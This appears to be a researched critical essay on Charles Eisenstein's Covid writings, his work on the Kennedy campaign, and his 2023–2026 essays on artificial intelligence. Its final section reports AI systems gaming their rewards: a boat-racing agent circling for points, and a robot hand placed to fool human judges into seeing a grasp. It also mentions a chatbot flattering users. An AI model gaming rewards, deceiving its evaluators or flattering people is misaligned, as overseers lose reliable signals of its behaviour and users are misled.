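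The vaccines did have serious side effects. Kristýna Faksová and colleagues (2024) followed 99 million vaccinated people in *COVID-19 vaccines and adverse events of special interest* and confirmed heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and rare blood clots in the brain after AstraZeneca's. Young men had the highest risk of heart inflammation. In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, Matthew Oster and colleagues (2022) counted about one case per 9,400 second doses of Pfizer among boys of 16 and 17, and most of those affected recovered quickly. In the Ioannidis estimate, about nine in ten of the people whose lives the vaccines saved were over sixty. The case for vaccinating a healthy teenage boy who had already had Covid was therefore much less clear than the case for vaccinating his grandmother, and public campaigns often failed to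 distinguish between them. Eisenstein's argument was much broader than this.

He also doubted that the unvaccinated put others at risk, and cited experts who thought the vaccinated were more likely to produce new variants. But Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta had all appeared before most countries had vaccinated many people. David Eyre and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Covid-19 Vaccination on Transmission of Alpha and Delta Variants*, found that people who caught Delta after two Pfizer doses passed it on about half as often as unvaccinated people, although the benefit faded within months. Refusing the vaccine in the summer of 2021 therefore added to other people's risk, but it added much less by the following winter, when Omicron was infecting almost everyone.

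He also claimed that the research system suppresses cheap generic drugs that greatly reduce deaths from Covid. The best counterexample is dexamethasone, a generic steroid. British researchers announced in June 2020 that it cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and hospitals began using it almost immediately. Large trials of ivermectin, the generic drug that vaccine sceptics most often recommended, found no such benefit.

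### The break with North Atlantic Books

Eleven days after the essay appeared, Tim McKee (2021) called it "harmful, hyperbolic, and antisemitic" in *Disavowing Disinformation*. McKee was the publisher of North Atlantic Books, which had brought out four of Eisenstein's books. He promised to donate the company's net earnings from them to the Disability Visibility Project, to a counselling service for frontline workers, and to Facing History and Ourselves, which teaches about the Holocaust and other forms of bigotry. He also urged Eisenstein to donate his royalties.

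McKee endorsed a rebuttal by Lissa Rankin, a doctor. The two sides had been friendly a year earlier, when Eisenstein quoted Rankin with approval in *The Coronation* on loneliness and on dying at home. A Tim McKee, probably the same man, commented under that essay that he "felt truth the whole time".

Eisenstein replied in *Charles Eisenstein, Antisemite*. He denied comparing vaccination campaigns to the Holocaust. He had said that they drew on some of the same social forces, and had answered "no" to his own question about whether the unvaccinated would end up in concentration camps. He added that his father's family were Russian and Polish Jews, and that relatives who stayed in Poland had died in the Warsaw ghetto. The charge of antisemitism looks wrong, since nothing in the earlier essay is hostile to Jews. McKee had better grounds for calling it hyperbolic. Eisenstein had opened it with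 a quotation from Goebbels and suggested that the Nazis were a better comparison than Rwanda because they too had invoked science, so readers had some reason to think of the Holocaust.

Eisenstein retreated on vaccine safety, saying that he had not substantiated his opinion, that it could be wrong and that he hoped it was. He stood by his doubts about transmission because his argument depended on them.

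Eisenstein and North Atlantic stopped working together that year. Chelsea Green published the essays as a collection, *The Coronation: Essays from the Covid Moment*, in July 2022. The company had already published a Covid book by the vaccine opponent Joseph Mercola, with a foreword by Kennedy.

### Speechwriter to a candidate

Eisenstein traces his part in the campaign to a raffle. One of his readers won a day of falconry with Kennedy in early 2023 and took Eisenstein as her guest, though he had no interest in falconry. At lunch, while someone else was talking at length, Kennedy turned to Eisenstein and asked what he thought, and the two were soon in frequent contact. In *A Major Life Change*, his announcement of May 2023, Eisenstein says Kennedy had known his work only "vaguely" until then, which is odd given the podcast interview less than a year before.

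Eisenstein joined the Kennedy campaign as an adviser and speechwriter and later became director of messaging. Kennedy was then challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination, and that October he became an independent. Eisenstein told his readers that he had grown weary of writing since about 2016 and had been praying for someone to put him to good use. He wrote that winning was not the final goal, but that he had "an uncanny premonition of victory". By March 2024 Kennedy was polling at 15 to 20 percent, which was very high for an independent but far short of what he needed to win.

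Eisenstein wanted the campaign to practise what he calls the transcendent center. He defines it in *Personal update* as a way to reconcile opponents by finding the assumptions both sides unknowingly share and the questions neither side asks. He distinguishes this from compromise.

Eisenstein uses homelessness as an example. People in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Seattle argue about whether the homeless may stay in a neighbourhood or must go elsewhere. Both sides assume there will be homeless people, and a compromise would move some of them. Eisenstein would ask instead why so many people are homeless, a question neither side has to answer while they argue about location. He compares the usual debate to choosing between a cortisone cream and a herbal salve for a rash. Relief from either may weaken the will to treat the underlying disease.

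The method works fairly well here, because the neglected question has an answer. Gregg Colburn and Clayton Page Aldern showed in *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem* (2022) that high rents and a shortage of vacant homes explain the differences in homelessness between American cities better than addiction or mental illness does. But a city that wants lower rents usually has to build more homes, and many homeowners will object because they don't want a block of flats next door, even though they may understand the causes of homelessness.

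Abortion is harder to resolve through a larger synthesis, because a president has to either sign a bill or veto it. Kennedy rarely mentioned abortion, and his campaign said that he did not want to inflame the issue. When a reporter asked whether Kennedy would sign a law restoring the national right to abortion, Eisenstein said that Kennedy would, a clear answer that took one side.

The method has another weakness, which appears in *Moving Beyond Two Sides-ism*. Eisenstein suggests there that left and right both ignore certain facts, among them the Kennedy assassination, UFOs and free energy, because those facts would make their quarrel irrelevant. Both sides may be overlooking something important, but they may also ignore free energy because nobody has ever produced it. Eisenstein treats shared silence as a clue without giving a way to tell these cases apart.

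In an interview for *RFK Jr.’s Campaign Isn’t So Sure About RFK Jr.’s Policy Ideas* (2024), published by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, Eisenstein discussed cutting military spending to a half or even a third of its current level, closing foreign bases and possibly retiring the aircraft carriers. The savings would pay for child care, which would cost about $100 billion by a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". He called that plan a first draft. Kennedy was also promising first-time buyers mortgages at 3 percent, when the market rate was above 7, and Eisenstein admitted that investors would have little reason to fund them. In *Sacred Economics*, he had given lenders a reason to accept low interest by proposing that idle money lose value, but the campaign's plan did not include that proposal.

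### Gaza, Costa Rica and the end of the campaign

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Kennedy defended Israel's war in Gaza and hesitated to call for a ceasefire. Eisenstein said that if he was on any side, it was that of Israeli and Palestinian peace activists, and he published his "passionate and ongoing disagreement" with Kennedy in his newsletter. He stayed with the campaign because he couldn't see how leaving would help anyone in the region, and because he thought a second term for either Trump or Biden would be a catastrophe.

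The Washington Times (2024) found that Eisenstein's company, More Beautiful World, had received $21,667 a month from the campaign in the last three months of 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent weeks in Costa Rica in early 2024 "reconnecting with spirit", and had recorded a podcast there in which he called some of Kennedy's ideas "actually repugnant". A long extract in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Hive of grifters* (2024), evidently from the same report, adds that he billed $14,000 a month instead of $21,000 because he was working less. The reduction makes the arrangement look more honest than the blog's title suggests, though few campaigns would pay a director of messaging $14,000 a month while he criticised the candidate in public.

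Eisenstein says his influence on the campaign "steadily diminished". He attributes this not to rivals but to the surrounding political culture, which he says could absorb only a very diluted version of what he had hoped to bring. In *RFK Jr.'s Former Speechwriter Explains Why Modern Life Feels So Disconnected*, he told Tim Doyle that the campaign seemed open to his ideas for a "golden moment" of several months, but that he "got squeezed out" as its media strategy and the candidate's routine became conventional. He kept trying to quit, but each time he stayed on the advice of an astrologer, a mentor or the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. He wondered whether he had become "a decorative philosopher", but affection for the team also kept him there.

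This is probably true. Campaigns need money and places on the ballot, and a speechwriter who regards victory as secondary will lose arguments to people who don't. But Eisenstein's account leaves out how unready his proposals were. It also gives little weight to his disagreement with Kennedy over Gaza, although war was the subject on which he had hoped the campaign would be most radical.

### The charge of conspirituality

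In 2011 the researchers Charlotte Ward and David Voas used the word "conspirituality" for a mixture of two beliefs, that a secret group controls or is trying to control society and that humanity is about to shift to a higher consciousness. Matthew Remski, Derek Beres and Julian Walker named their podcast Conspirituality. It follows the spread of conspiracy theories through yoga and wellness circles. The podcast's *Coronation for Whom?* questions the premises, credentials and rhetorical techniques behind *The Coronation*, and asks what captivated Dorsey.

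Eisenstein has always held the second belief, which he calls the Age of Reunion. He came to the first gradually. In *The Coronation* he neither endorsed nor rejected the theory of a planned pandemic, and thought that civilization's habit of control could produce the same result without a plot. Sixteen months later, in *Mob Morality*, he wrote that he now believed both explanations and saw the conspiracy as a symptom of the deeper habit. He then held both of the beliefs in Ward and Voas's definition, so the label had become accurate.

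The campaign gave Eisenstein's critics new grounds for criticism. Anna Merlan reported for Vice News, in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Gives the Game Away* (2023), that he had joined leading anti-vaccine activists, including Mercola and Del Bigtree, at a fundraising event that June. Three days later Michelle Goldberg discussed the campaign in a New York Times column, *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the Coalition of the Distrustful*. The writer Baratunde, in *The Important and Dangerous Campaign of RFK Jr*, recognised Eisenstein's language of reconciliation on Kennedy's website and liked some of it, but objected that Kennedy was crossing the political divide with the help of people who wanted to deepen it. Eisenstein had in effect answered this kind of criticism in his announcement, where he wrote of media smears and predicted that people who listened to Kennedy would not believe them, but this answer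 addressed Kennedy's character and not his associates.

Evans (2024), in *RFK Jr's maloca of mystical politics*, takes his title from the Amazonian longhouses where people drink ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. He noticed that many of Kennedy's advisers and supporters used psychedelics, and that many, including Eisenstein, talked of miracles. Eisenstein had said that America left its proper "timeline" when John F. Kennedy was shot, and that another Kennedy might resume it. Evans thinks psychedelics amplify political divisions, rather than dissolving them as enthusiasts hope, and draw each person into a separate set of beliefs. His evidence is a handful of celebrities, too few to establish what the drugs do. He is more persuasive about faith, since someone who expects a miracle has little reason to change course when the polls are bad.

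After the campaign, Eisenstein said he seldom answers such critics because he is bored by the question of whether he is a right-winger, a New Ager or deranged. He also tends to take every comment in good faith, and once lay awake for hours over a stranger's remark that he had become arrogant. He apologised to the sincere critics he had ignored. His explanation makes it understandable that he skips online comments, but it does not apply to Evans or Merlan, who criticise his judgment and his allies.

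### After Kennedy joined Trump

Kennedy suspended his campaign in August 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump. Eisenstein had expected a second Trump term to be a catastrophe. In *Shades of Many Colors*, posted that September, Eisenstein said he would not join Trump's campaign but was willing to influence Trump's thinking if anybody asked. He said he was very happy to be out of politics and began a week without news.

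Trump won, and Kennedy became his health secretary in February 2025. That month Eisenstein sympathised with the new administration's attack on the establishment and some of its aims, but doubted its methods. His criticism hardened in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran and he concluded that Trump had broken his promises of peace. In his March 2026 essay *The Age of Peace is Very Close*, he still maintained that war is becoming obsolete. The essay lists the American wars of his lifetime, beginning with his father shouting at the television over Vietnam.

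In September 2026 Kennedy told the Republican convention that his ideals had found a home in the party. On the podcast *Why Should I Trust You?*, Eisenstein said he and Kennedy were no longer close and that he was "appalled" by some of Kennedy's positions. "I think he's a good man," he said. "I don't want him to be President." He said he would not work on another Kennedy campaign, which he expected to be very different from the one he had believed, "with maybe some degree of naivete", he was joining.

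## Essays on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Eisenstein began writing about artificial intelligence in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out and shortly before he announced that he was working for Kennedy. He had argued since *The Ascent of Humanity* that words and numbers help people control things but hide what is particular about each one. Chatbots learn from recorded language, so he saw them as the latest stage in that history.

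Eisenstein's first text on artificial intelligence, *On the cusp* (2023), is a long written conversation with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and a healer and musician known as Freely. That August he posted a shorter essay, *From Homogeneity and Bedlam to Sense and Sensibility*. After the Kennedy campaign he published *Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (2025), which *Kosmos Journal* reprinted as *Have We Outsourced Our Thinking?*. The magazine *Heartfulness* then ran his *Virtual Intelligence* in two parts, in October and November 2025.

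### What numbers leave out

In the conversation with Hunt and Freely, Eisenstein argues that AI suits problems people can put into numbers. A computer turns one set of data into another. If part of reality is qualitative, no data set contains that part, and collecting more data won't help, because "no amount of quantity adds up to quality". His main example of such a quality is the sense of having a body. He thinks people will find good uses for AI if they remember this limit, but will otherwise hand policing, credit and government to systems that always leave something out.

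Eisenstein adds that, if Einstein was right, nobody can simulate acceleration. Einstein's equivalence principle implies almost the opposite, because a passenger in a closed cabin can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. Flight simulators use this by tilting the cabin back so that the pilot's weight presses him into the seat. Eisenstein may mean only that data can't produce the feeling without a moving cabin, which is true.

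A more serious problem is that a machine may not need a quality to do a job that involves it. A program that has never tasted a peach could still learn which peaches people will like. In 2023 Eisenstein wrote that AI could not perform most of the important tasks well. By the second part of *Virtual Intelligence*, he accepted that language models had "equaled and exceeded human cognition in many realms", and his objection had shifted from their abilities to their capacity to feel.

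Eisenstein uses protein folding to show how a machine can succeed without understanding. A protein's shape depends on forces among thousands of atoms, too many to calculate directly. He says AI ignores the physics and looks for patterns linking a new protein to those whose shapes scientists know. This is mostly right, but John Jumper and colleagues (2021) say in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* that they built physical and biological knowledge into AlphaFold, the best-known system.

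### Skills that wither

*Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* starts from the observation that people lose abilities they hand over to tools. Drivers who always follow GPS, for example, stop learning their way around. Eisenstein also says people in cultures without writing could hear an epic once and repeat it word for word. The evidence for this second claim is poor. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Albert Lord described Yugoslav singers who insisted they had repeated a song exactly, although recordings showed they had recomposed it.

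Eisenstein grants that writing made new kinds of thought possible, but AI worries him more than writing does because it takes over many mental tasks at once. To summarize an article, for instance, a reader must decide which points matter, and comes to understand the article by making those decisions. Someone who gets the summary from a machine skips this work, and Eisenstein expects the ability to shrink like the eyes of a cave fish. On The Great Simplification in August 2026, he said that "thinking itself becomes a product", much as *Sacred Economics* describes businesses taking over child care and cooking and selling them back to people.

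Trials support Eisenstein's view in cases where AI does a student's work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse in the exam, which they took without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without one.

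Adults show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

Studies of AI tutors in real courses conflict. *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks with its tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger students gained most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades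 by 0.37 standard deviations. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may explain part of the difference, but one study measured test scores and the other measured grades.

All these trials measure whether people acquire a skill. Eisenstein also says that people lose skills they already have, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Still, Eisenstein's warning looks sound for people who let a machine do the thinking, and much weaker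 for people who use one to practise.

Eisenstein asked ChatGPT to write an essay in his style. He thought the result read as if a smart teenager had stitched together pieces of his old work. Then he wondered whether the imitation was accurate, since when he is tired he too fits any topic to a familiar idea, such as separation or the gift.

### Models that feed on themselves

In August 2023 Eisenstein read a new paper by Sina Alemohammad, Josue Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. Developers train new models on data from the internet, which was filling with AI-generated pictures and text. The researchers wanted to know what would happen after several rounds of training models on the output of earlier ones.

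Researchers trained image generators in three kinds of loop. When each generation learned only from pictures made by the one before, the pictures became worse, less varied or both, and faint cross-hatching on faces grew stronger each time. Keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding enough new photographs in every generation stopped it. The researchers also imitated people who post only their best pictures online, which kept quality up but made variety disappear faster.

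Eisenstein thought the same thing had happened to culture. He wrote that people make films about toys based on films based on comic books, and memes about other memes. He noticed it in his own mind too, and said he could not have written the essay without visiting the ocean that day. He described the experiment as a test of large language models, but it tested image generators.

Later work makes the danger look smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that new material on the internet usually adds to the old rather than replacing it. They compared the two cases in a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows by the same amount every time, so the thirtieth model has thirty times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter of the original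 error, because its output makes up half the data and the error it adds is proportional to the square of that share. The third adds a ninth, and the total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, levels off at about 1.64 times the original error. Experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

In his 2025 essay, Eisenstein says that mixing old data with new only delays the decline, which is true of some experiments but not of these. In *Model Collapse Won’t Happen*, Gwern gives a simpler reason to doubt the decline, which is that it hasn't happened yet. Models have improved greatly since 2023, while the internet has filled with their output. Developers select their data, and they also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These checks bring in information from outside the loop, which Eisenstein said the models needed, although he was referring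 to the ocean.

The evidence better supports what he says about sameness. Naked Capitalism's *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI system drew a picture, another described it, and the description became the prompt for the next picture. One sequence began with a prime minister struggling to sell a fragile peace deal and ended, after many rounds, with an empty room with fancy furniture. No people took part in the loop, however, and people usually reject some of what a machine gives them. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike.

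### Three levels of orthodoxy

Eisenstein thinks AI also makes it harder to hold unusual ideas, and he finds orthodoxy in it at three levels. At the shallowest, companies deliberately train their models to favour certain political, scientific and medical views. The next is the training data, in which a few schools of thought dominate, so a chatbot answers with the "Wikipedia version of reality". The deepest is the way a model reasons and writes, with its lists, its "therefore" and its constant politeness. A model trained on every Taoist text may still discuss Taoism like an educated Western professional. He wonders what a chatbot would be like if it had learned only from African storytellers, revival preachers and Taoist sages.

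There is good evidence for the deliberate kind. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to several models. Some of the models that companies had adjusted with human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of some groups poorly, including people over 65.

His examples of what the data suppress are less persuasive. He lists cold fusion, water memory and anti-gravity among the ideas a chatbot will neglect. *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, by Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues (2019), describes several years of Google-funded experiments that found no sign of cold fusion. A chatbot that doubts cold fusion may be repeating the majority view, but the evidence also supports that doubt.

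The hardest case for Eisenstein comes from mathematics. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits by the school method takes about a trillion steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that no method could take fewer than roughly *n* log *n* steps for numbers of *n* digits, or about 20 million here. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reached that figure in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps. Harvey wrote in a note on it that month that mathematicians had widely believed the old figure to be the best possible.

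Eisenstein had written that a model's output is "necessarily orthodox" because it reflects the prevailing patterns in its training data. That data included the expert belief that no such algorithm existed, yet an AI system found one. He could reply that he meant forms of thought, not single results. The algorithm is surprising, but it is still analytical reasoning about quantities, the kind of work he expected AI to do well.

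That reply preserves the deepest level of his theory but not all of the level above it, since a model can evidently overturn a belief that dominates its data. It also makes the theory hard to test, because any discovery that a model can explain in ordinary prose or mathematics would count as orthodox in form, as would most of Eisenstein's essays.

### Is anyone there?

*Virtual Intelligence* begins by comparing a good concert, where the band plays to that night's audience, with a recording, which isn't directed at anyone in particular. Eisenstein then describes listening to the crickets outside his window. They chirp more slowly when the air cools and fall silent when someone comes near, which a recording can't do. He thinks people surrounded by such substitutes learn to distrust their senses and come to feel unreal themselves. A chatbot goes further than a recording because it imitates someone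 who understands.

Eisenstein faults recordings for not responding to the listener, but a chatbot does respond to the person using it, as a live cricket does. He thinks the chatbot lacks feeling. "No one is understanding you," he writes, and he compares it to a psychopath who has learned what other people say when they care.

He expects chatbots to encourage delusions, because they are trained to be agreeable, whereas a friend has a body and feelings that may contradict a wild idea. He was right to worry about this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. He also expects chatbots to deepen loneliness once people realize that nobody was there. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used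 a chatbot most were lonelier and saw less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Eisenstein imagines a philosopher objecting that a perfect imitation of caring would be as good as the real thing if nobody ever discovered it. He cheerfully admits that his preference for the real thing is irrational, but says that a reader would eventually sense something phony. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people who described a difficult situation felt more heard by replies from AI than by replies from other people, but felt less heard when they learned that AI had written them. The participants cared whether a person was there, as Eisenstein says they should, but they couldn't tell from the words. The experiment used single replies, so he might still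 be right about a friendship that lasts years.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could follow all the rules and still understand nothing. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside think somebody in the room understands them. In 2023 Eisenstein called the argument unsound, because the man is only one component and the whole room might understand. That is a standard reply to Searle, and it makes Eisenstein's later position harder to defend. If a system of rules might understand Chinese, he can't show that a chatbot understands nothing just by saying "it is a calculator".

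So he needs another reason, and he bases it on the body. People learn "rough" by touching rough things, and some of that experience stays in the word's meaning even when they speak of a rough trip. A language model is trained only on how people use the word. Eisenstein draws on theories that treat the mind as embodied, embedded in its surroundings, extended into tools and enacted through what a creature does. He says these have "supplanted" computational theories, but they have not. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so a machine with the right organization could understand without a biological body. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, with about a third in favour.

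The evidence suggests that words alone can teach more than Eisenstein allows. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They report in *Emergent World Representations* (2023) that the model had formed an internal map of the board, and that when they altered this map, the model's moves changed to match. Similarly, Judy Kim and colleagues found in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021) that people blind from birth reason much as sighted people do about why objects have the colours they do.

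These results are limited, since a blind person still has a body and an Othello board is a very small world. But they suggest that a system may grasp how things relate to one another, and use that knowledge, without being conscious. Eisenstein doesn't distinguish this kind of understanding from consciousness. He is probably right that current chatbots don't feel sympathy, although nobody has a test that could prove it, and they could lack sympathy and still understand some things.

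### Spirits in the random numbers

Another 2025 essay, *The Staggering Implications of Non-Deterministic AI (Part 1)*, complicates his claim that nobody is there. Eisenstein suggests that conscious beings may speak through chatbots, as he believes one speaks to him through the *I Ching*. He doesn't think the machine itself is conscious. He compares it to a marionette and asks who is pulling the strings.

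The argument depends on how a chatbot picks its words. It gives each possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability, then uses a string of random-looking numbers to choose one. Eisenstein shows how a formula can make such a string. Multiplying 6 by 5, adding 1 and taking the remainder after dividing by 16 gives 15. Repeating this with each result gives 12, then 13, then 2. The starting number, or seed, determines the whole string. Computers often take their seeds from electrical noise, and he traces this noise to quantum events that have no physical cause. He thinks consciousness can influence those events, and so choose the reply.

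Eisenstein says a "large and persuasive" literature shows minds affecting random number generators. In *Examining Psychokinesis* (2006), Holger Bösch and colleagues combined 380 such experiments and found a tiny effect that was smaller in larger experiments. They thought selective publication could explain this pattern. Even a spirit able to influence the seed would have to know in advance which of billions of seeds led to the message it wanted.

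Eisenstein also says that programmers can shut consciousness out by making the model always choose the most likely word, so that its answer never varies. But Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, trace unpredictable output to ordinary arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and large systems don't always add in the same order. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model chooses.

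He concedes that his argument rests on "experience and analogy, not hard science". He sensibly advises readers to beware of any voice that flatters them or assigns them a grand cosmic role. But this advice will be harder to follow for a lonely reader who reads in one essay that no one is there and in another that an ancestor might be.

### The original alignment problem

AI researchers call the difficulty of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and well-being the "alignment problem". Eisenstein considers it the latest form of an "original alignment problem" that began when people started naming things. He argues that words, money and measurements help people act together only while they stay connected to what they stand for. He had already described how money can grow as forests disappear, and how carbon targets can be used to justify flooding a valley. He considers labels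 for groups of people an older and worse example, because they make it easier to enslave or kill those people. He thinks AI will speed up the pursuit of whatever symbols a society gives it, so he suggests that the "A" in "AI" should stand for "amplified".

His remedy is regular contact with the world outside symbols. He wrote the essay in Taiwan, where he had just climbed a hill, leaned against the rock near the summit and asked whether he could continue. He felt he had permission but chose not to climb the last 20 feet. He compares such moments to the new photographs that an image model needs to keep its output from getting worse.

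Eisenstein thinks symbols have always been dangerous, but he doesn't reject AI, just as he doesn't want to give up language or money. "I'm not anti-AI," he said in 2026, adding that he uses it all the time and that nobody yet knows what it is for. He asks it to comment on his ideas but doesn't let it write his essays, because he wants readers to hear from a person.

Eisenstein says symbols lose their connection to what they represent, and engineers have long known a version of this problem. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 percent more than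 human players, so the score no longer reflected success in the race.

The obvious fix, bringing human judgment back in, can fail in the same way. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray reported training a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges see depth. Eisenstein's call for contact with reality is broadly right, but most of the work is in details like these, which he doesn't discuss.

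He says even less about machines that act on their own. In half a sentence near the end of the 2025 essay, he mentions that AI might do harm "as an autonomous agent itself". The boat pursued a bad goal without having feelings, and a much more capable program could do so just as mechanically. His view that AI is a calculator without feelings may make this danger seem remote.

Hunt pressed for regulation throughout his 2023 conversation with Eisenstein and described his own work with state and federal lawmakers. Eisenstein neither supported nor opposed regulation. He proposed asking whether a policy would create more relationships among people and with nature, then admitted that a mob is also full of relationships and that the quality of relationships matters. These criteria would give little help to a lawmaker deciding whether to require safety tests before a company releases a model.
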